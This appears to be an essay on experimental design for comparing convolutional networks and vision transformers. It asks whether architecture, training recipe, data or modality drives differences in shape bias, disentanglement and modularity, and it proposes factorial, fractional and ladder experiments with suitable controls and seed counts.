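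*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compared a ResNet-50 with a version that replaces every convolution with local attention. With the same hyperparameters, their shape biases were 23.2% and 20.2%. Changes to training had a far larger effect. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise, cropping images less tightly and training for longer raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, although its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

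Convolution doesn't cause these networks to rely on texture. Architecture still matters, because AlexNet and VGG-16 are both convolutional but had shape biases of 28.2% and 11.2%, respectively.

Omitting a control can also lead researchers to credit the wrong factor. In another experiment by Hermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.9% when trained with labels and 37.0% when trained with SimCLR, an objective that needs no labels. But SimCLR also uses strong augmentation. When they trained the network with labels and the same augmentation, its shape bias was 40.4%, so the apparent benefit of the objective came from the augmentation.

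They also trained two architectures on the same three objectives, which gives a real example of a main effect:

| Objective | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 29.8% | 21.9% | 7.9 |
| Say how far the image is rotated | 47.0% | 32.3% | 14.7 |
| Match altered copies of an image | 29.9% | 14.4% | 15.5 |

AlexNet leads by 12.7 points on average across the objectives. Hermann and colleagues describe the effects of architecture and objective as largely independent, since the objectives rank similarly in both networks. But the gaps for the other two objectives are almost twice the gap in the first row, so a reader who saw only that row would underestimate the effect of architecture.

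Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned the test because, in the images with conflicting cues, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage. They instead removed one cue at a time and recorded how much of its accuracy a network kept. To remove local shape, for example, they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after basic training and 62% after a modern recipe. A vision transformer with more than three times as many weights kept 64%.

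Even with the recipe, EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that architecture or limited capacity may still play a role in this case, and they leave measuring the relative contributions of architecture and training to future work.

Some differences between architectures remain when training is matched more closely. Bai and colleagues found DeiT-S ahead of ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on difficult natural photographs, 9.9 on corrupted images and 4.7 on images with altered textures. After varying the training recipes, they attribute most of this advantage to the transformer's architecture, although augmentation explains another gap between the same two networks.

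In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,038 models, using fragmented drawings to test contour integration, the ability to join broken outlines into an object. A model's score correlated strongly with the size of its training dataset (r = 0.814). In a regression that also included compute and architecture, architecture had a much smaller average t-value than dataset size.

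A t-value shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. It tends to be small for a family with few members, and the survey had 257 ViTs but only 11 TinyViTs. Dataset size and compute were also closely correlated. The survey is good evidence that data matters, but weaker evidence that architecture doesn't. Lonnqvist and colleagues also found an effect of data when they trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with and without added fragmented images. The added images gave the network a preference for line segments that follow a contour.

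Comparisons with the human brain give similar results. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reports that Conwell and colleagues matched the training of convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that both predict activity in the visual system about equally well. The objective and the training images mattered more than architecture. None of these studies measured modularity, so their methods are useful here, but their findings may not apply.

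In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for an ability from those that are necessary. They showed that some visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections, although other researchers had suggested that they do. Similarly, one modular transformer would prove that convolution isn't necessary for modularity, but it wouldn't show how often transformers become modular.

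### Training every combination

The most direct design is a full factorial experiment, which trains every combination of the chosen values:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Fully connected, convolutional, transformer | 3 |
| Modality | Images, text | 2 |
| Objective | Classification, prediction of missing parts | 2 |
| Weight decay | None, moderate, strong | 3 |
| Dropout | None, moderate | 2 |
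| Width | Narrow, medium, wide | 3 |
| Seed | Five repeated runs | 5 |

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 settings and 1,080 runs. Each architecture appears in 360 runs, under the same conditions as the others. Every run helps estimate every effect, so the design is much more efficient than a separate experiment for each factor. It also reveals interactions, which a study that varies one factor at a time from a single starting point can miss.

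Holding a factor fixed takes less compute than varying it, but supports a narrower conclusion. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) compares two training protocols in one small vision transformer on three datasets, with dropout set to zero throughout. Dropout therefore can't explain any difference between the protocols, but the experiment doesn't show whether the difference would be the same with dropout.

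The factorial design has its own weaknesses. "Moderate" weight decay may be mild for a convolutional network and severe for a transformer. Comparing widths requires a rule for adjusting the learning rate, such as maximal update parametrization. Some combinations may barely learn, and excluding them would mean selecting networks by their results. The conclusions also apply only to the factors in the table, because the optimizer, augmentation, depth and number of steps are each fixed at one value.

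#### Fewer runs

A fractional design trains only a chosen subset of the combinations. For instance, each pairing of an architecture with a weight decay could use only one of the three widths, with widths assigned as in a Latin square so that every architecture and every weight decay still appears with every width. This leaves 72 settings and 360 runs.

The saving has a price, which is easiest to see with three factors that have two values each. Instead of all eight combinations, suppose a researcher trains four:

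| Architecture | Dropout | Weight decay | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Yes | Yes | 0.60 |
| Convolutional | No | No | 0.60 |
| Transformer | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| Transformer | No | Yes | 0.50 |

The plan can't distinguish the effect of architecture from an interaction between dropout and weight decay, even though each architecture gets dropout once and weight decay once. The convolutional network leads by 0.10, but the scores would be the same if architecture had no effect and any network did worse with exactly one kind of regularization than with both or neither. The Latin square likewise mixes the effect of architecture with part of any interaction between weight decay and width.

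Three-way interactions do occur. In small fully connected networks, Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features dominated the activity under every optimizer when there was no dropout. With moderate dropout and training to convergence, Adam gave hard features a slight advantage, while plain gradient descent still favoured easy ones. Earlier in training, easy features dominated under Adam too. Because the result depends on the combination of dropout, optimizer and training length, a fractional factorial design that assumes no three-way interactions would give misleading results.

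Another way to save runs is to sample recipes at random. A researcher sets a range for each setting, draws perhaps 100 complete recipes, and trains all three architectures on each, for a total of 300 runs. Adding more settings to the recipe doesn't increase the number of runs. If the gap between two architectures varies from recipe to recipe with a standard deviation of 0.10, its average over 100 recipes has a standard error of 0.01. The variation also shows how much the gap depends on training, although finding out which setting is responsible takes further analysis. The method's weakness is that the result depends on the chosen ranges. Ranges taken from transformer research would produce many recipes that suit transformers.

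### Twelve thousand models with one architecture

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) ran a large factorial experiment on disentanglement, which is closely related to modularity. A disentangled representation gives each underlying property of the data, such as an object's colour or position, its own coordinate. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and reconstruct the image from them. They varied the objective (six meant to encourage disentanglement), the regularization strength (six for each objective), the dataset (seven) and the random seed (50), and trained one model for each combination, or 12,600 in total.

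Within a dataset, the objective explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. The objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one. Comparing only one network per objective could therefore have ranked almost any objective first.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings carry over to other datasets and measures. They picked the setting with the best score for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model. It did at least as well in 80.7% of cases on the same dataset and measure, 59.3% on a different dataset, and 54.9% when both the dataset and measure changed. A ranking of architectures based on one dataset and one score might carry over just as poorly.

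Data alone provably can't guarantee disentanglement. If two independent properties each follow a bell curve of the same width, rotating them by 45 degrees mixes them completely but leaves the distribution of their paired values unchanged. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the original properties from the mixed ones, so any preference for the originals has to come from the model or from special structure in the dataset. This is a reason to expect architecture to matter, though the proof doesn't show how much.

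The experiment by Locatello and colleagues can't show whether architecture affects modularity, because all 12,600 models share one convolutional architecture. They deliberately fixed the architecture, optimizer and batch size to isolate the effect of regularization. They also chose all the settings in advance; adding more after seeing the results would have biased the study. The same design would work well for comparing architectures.

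This took about 2.5 years of computing on a single graphics processor of the time. At the same average time per model, 1,080 runs would take about eleven weeks. Networks trained on ImageNet or on large text collections need far more computing, so a full factorial experiment is realistic mainly for small networks. Researchers could then test the most important effects in a few large ones.

### A ladder from ResNet to a vision transformer

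A ladder changes one network into another in small steps and measures it at each step. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built part of one in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They started with ResNet-50 and added features of the Swin transformer one at a time to reach ConvNeXt. The training recipe changed in the second row and stayed fixed after that, and each accuracy from that row on is an average over three seeds.

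| Step | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original recipe | 76.1% |
| Modern recipe | 78.8% |
| More blocks in the third stage | 79.4% |
| Separate patches at the input | 79.5% |
| Depthwise filters and wider layers | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.6% |
| Depthwise filters moved to the start of the block | 79.9% |
| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.6% |
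| One activation function per block | 81.3% |
| One normalization layer per block | 81.4% |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the training recipe alone added 2.7 points of accuracy, and the nine architectural steps together added 2.6. Researchers could also compute modularity scores for the same sequence of models.

The step to one activation function per block would be especially informative because it leaves no activation function acting on the residual sum. If that step made single units less monosemantic but left subspaces equally separable, it would have changed only how features align with units. The later step, which replaces batch normalization with layer normalization, would test another suspected cause.

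Changing ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt one step at a time isolates the effects of design choices better than comparing the two finished networks, but each step's measured effect depends on the order. Moving the depthwise filters lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which looks harmful by itself, but the move prepared for larger filters, which raised accuracy by the same amount. Adding each change separately to ResNet-50, and removing each separately from ConvNeXt, would show which effects depend on other changes. Some steps also combined two changes, such as introducing depthwise filters while increasing the width from 64 to 96 channels, and the amount of compute rose and fell between steps.

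This ladder does not include attention. Extending it to a vision transformer takes at least two more steps: replacing the depthwise filters with attention inside small windows, as in Swin, and then letting attention cover the whole image at a single resolution, as in ViT. The attention version of ResNet-50 in Hermann and colleagues' study shows that attention can replace convolutional filters even without the other changes.

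### Both architectures on both kinds of data

Researchers can separate architecture from modality by training one convolutional network and one transformer on images, and another of each on text. If the two language models had similarly few monosemantic units and the two image models had similarly many, the contrast between InceptionV1 and language models would be due to the data.

The four networks need a common task. One option is to turn images into sequences of tokens and train every network to predict the next token, with the same vocabulary size, sequence length and number of training steps. A convolutional network can do this if its filters cover only earlier tokens. This makes the objectives nearly identical, but a filter that slides along a sequence processes an image quite differently from one that slides across a two-dimensional grid, so the result might not apply to ordinary image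 classifiers.

A second version keeps the usual grid for images and trains all four networks to fill in missing parts. This is closer to normal practice, but it means the convolutional networks for text and images are wired differently. Running both versions would show whether that difference matters.

Even a perfect crossing treats modality as a single factor, so if modality had an effect, researchers would need further experiments on its parts. For example, they could remove rare words from the text and see whether units become more monosemantic.

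### Tasks with a known modular solution

Nobody knows how modular the best solution is for natural data. Artificial tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter builds the data from known rules and can check whether separate parts of the network have learned separate rules.

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) applies this idea to networks with modules built in. Its collapse scores measure whether some modules go unused, and its specialization scores measure whether different modules handle different rules. The modular systems generally did better than undivided ones, but with ordinary end-to-end training they did not reach the best possible specialization. An architecture with a module for each rule therefore does not guarantee full specialization.

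Researchers could train convolutional networks and transformers on a task with known structure, where one output combines two independent sub-problems, as in Filan and colleagues' paired images. They could then vary how much the sub-problems share and check whether each architecture's modularity score changes to match. This would isolate the tendency to find a modular solution, because the ideal answer is the same for every network.

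The approach has two limits. A network may solve the task perfectly in a way the experimenter didn't foresee, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean failure. The task's layout can also favour one design, as with the paired images, so each task needs several layouts.

Networks with known structure can also help test the tools. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built an artificial network with critical parts, redundant pairs and pairs that act in combination. A method that removes parts found the critical parts and redundant pairs but did not reliably find the combinations. If one architecture relies more on such combinations than another, a similar method could misjudge how separate its functions are.

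### Untrained and shuffled networks

Untrained networks and copies with shuffled weights can serve as controls in every design, and they require no extra training runs.

Suppose a convolutional network scores 0.35 on a modularity measure before training and 0.60 after, while a transformer scores 0.25 and 0.50. Training added 0.25 to both, so the final gap of 0.10 existed before training. If the measure works equally well for both architectures, the gap is an effect of architecture, but it isn't evidence that convolution leads a network to learn more modular features. If it doesn't, the gap may only reflect a difference in how the measure applies to the two designs.

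Subtracting the untrained score assumes that equal gains mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, which may be false near its limits. Comparing with shuffled copies can also mislead, as it did for L1. It is therefore best to report the trained, untrained and shuffled scores separately.

### What to measure, and how many networks to train

No single score covers modularity, so each network needs at least three kinds of measurement:

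- **Structure.** The experimenter computes the n-cut, both raw and relative to shuffled copies.
- **Separation of subspaces.** The experimenter tests for double dissociations at the unit, orthogonal and linear levels.
- **Side effects.** The experimenter changes one feature until a fixed share of the relevant answers flips, say half, and records how many unrelated answers change.

The third measurement needs the fixed share because a weak intervention has few side effects in any network. The measures may well give conflicting results. In Locatello and colleagues' study, five of the six disentanglement scores were correlated with one another, but the sixth, called Modularity, was not correlated with the rest. Researchers should therefore name their main measure before they see the results.

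Controlled comparisons should also treat the trained network as the unit of analysis. A convolutional layer may have 512 channels, but they all come from one training run, so they are not independent evidence about the architecture. With thousands of channels, a test can show clearly that two particular networks differ, even though a new seed might reverse the result. Training several SAEs on one network doesn't help, because that only shows how much the SAEs vary. For comparison, Lampinen and colleagues repeated their main experiments with 10 to 128 seeds or datasets.

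Five seeds are enough for some purposes in the factorial experiment and too few for others. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard errors are:

| Estimate | Runs it compares | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two architectures in one setting | 5 and 5 | 0.032 |
| Main effect between two architectures | 360 and 360 | 0.004 |
| Change in that gap when dropout is added | Four groups of 180 | 0.007 |

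The design can easily detect a main effect of 0.02, but a gap of 0.05 in a single setting could be chance. Detecting that gap in four experiments out of five would take about 17 seeds per architecture. These standard errors apply only to the settings tested. A claim about recipes in general also depends on how many different recipes are tested, and extra seeds can't make up for testing too few.

### Telling the explanations apart

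The next table shows how different results would bear on the question.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The gap has the same sign and a similar size in nearly all settings, on all three measures | An effect of architecture |
| The gap disappears when another factor is equal, and changing that factor within each architecture reproduces it | A confound |
| The gap grows, shrinks or reverses between settings by more than seeds can explain | An interaction |
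| The gap appears for single units but not for subspaces or side effects | An effect of architecture on alignment with units |
| The gap is equally large before training | An effect of the wiring or the measure, not of learning |
| The gap is smaller than its uncertainty | No conclusion |

Both halves of the second row are necessary. If a gap disappears when both networks use dropout, dropout might have caused it, or dropout might push both scores to the top of the scale. Removing dropout from both architectures would help distinguish these explanations, because if dropout caused the gap, removing it should lower both scores by roughly the original gap.

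Several rows can apply at once. For example, architecture might have a moderate effect in every setting and a larger one under strong weight decay. A fair summary would then give the main effect and the range of gaps, and name the settings where the gap is largest.

### What existing public models allow

Researchers can already run some of these comparisons on public models with little effort. The easiest is to compare training recipes on a fixed architecture, using pairs such as the two versions of ResNet-50 in Burgert and colleagues' study.

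Some existing networks also allow approximately matched comparisons between architectures. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compares a large ConvNeXt with a large vision transformer, DeiT3-L, both trained on standard ImageNet with labels. Predicting finger measurements from ConvNeXt's activity explained 40.5% of the variance, compared with 37.9% for DeiT3-L. Training ConvNeXt on the larger ImageNet-22k raised its figure to 45.5%, so more data made about twice as much difference as architecture. Measuring modularity in these three networks would allow the same comparison for modularity. The result would be only suggestive, because there is one network of each kind and the two architectures differ in size (198 million and 304 million weights).

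For text, Mamba and Pythia could test whether attention affects the separation of functions, but not whether convolution does.

A regression over hundreds of downloaded models can suggest causes but not isolate them. Public collections also have gaps, so Lonnqvist and colleagues trained about 500 more models to cover smaller datasets and networks. Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 models, which are well suited to studying how much modularity measures vary between seeds, but not to comparing architectures.

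Researchers can create an untrained control for any model with public code by giving it new random weights. The other designs mostly need new training, because public models are usually single runs and don't cover every combination of architecture, dropout and weight decay. Crossing architecture with modality would also require convolutional language models that match existing transformers in data, size and training length. A factorial experiment with small networks and known tasks would probably require the least compute, followed by the ladder on ImageNet with at least five seeds per step.
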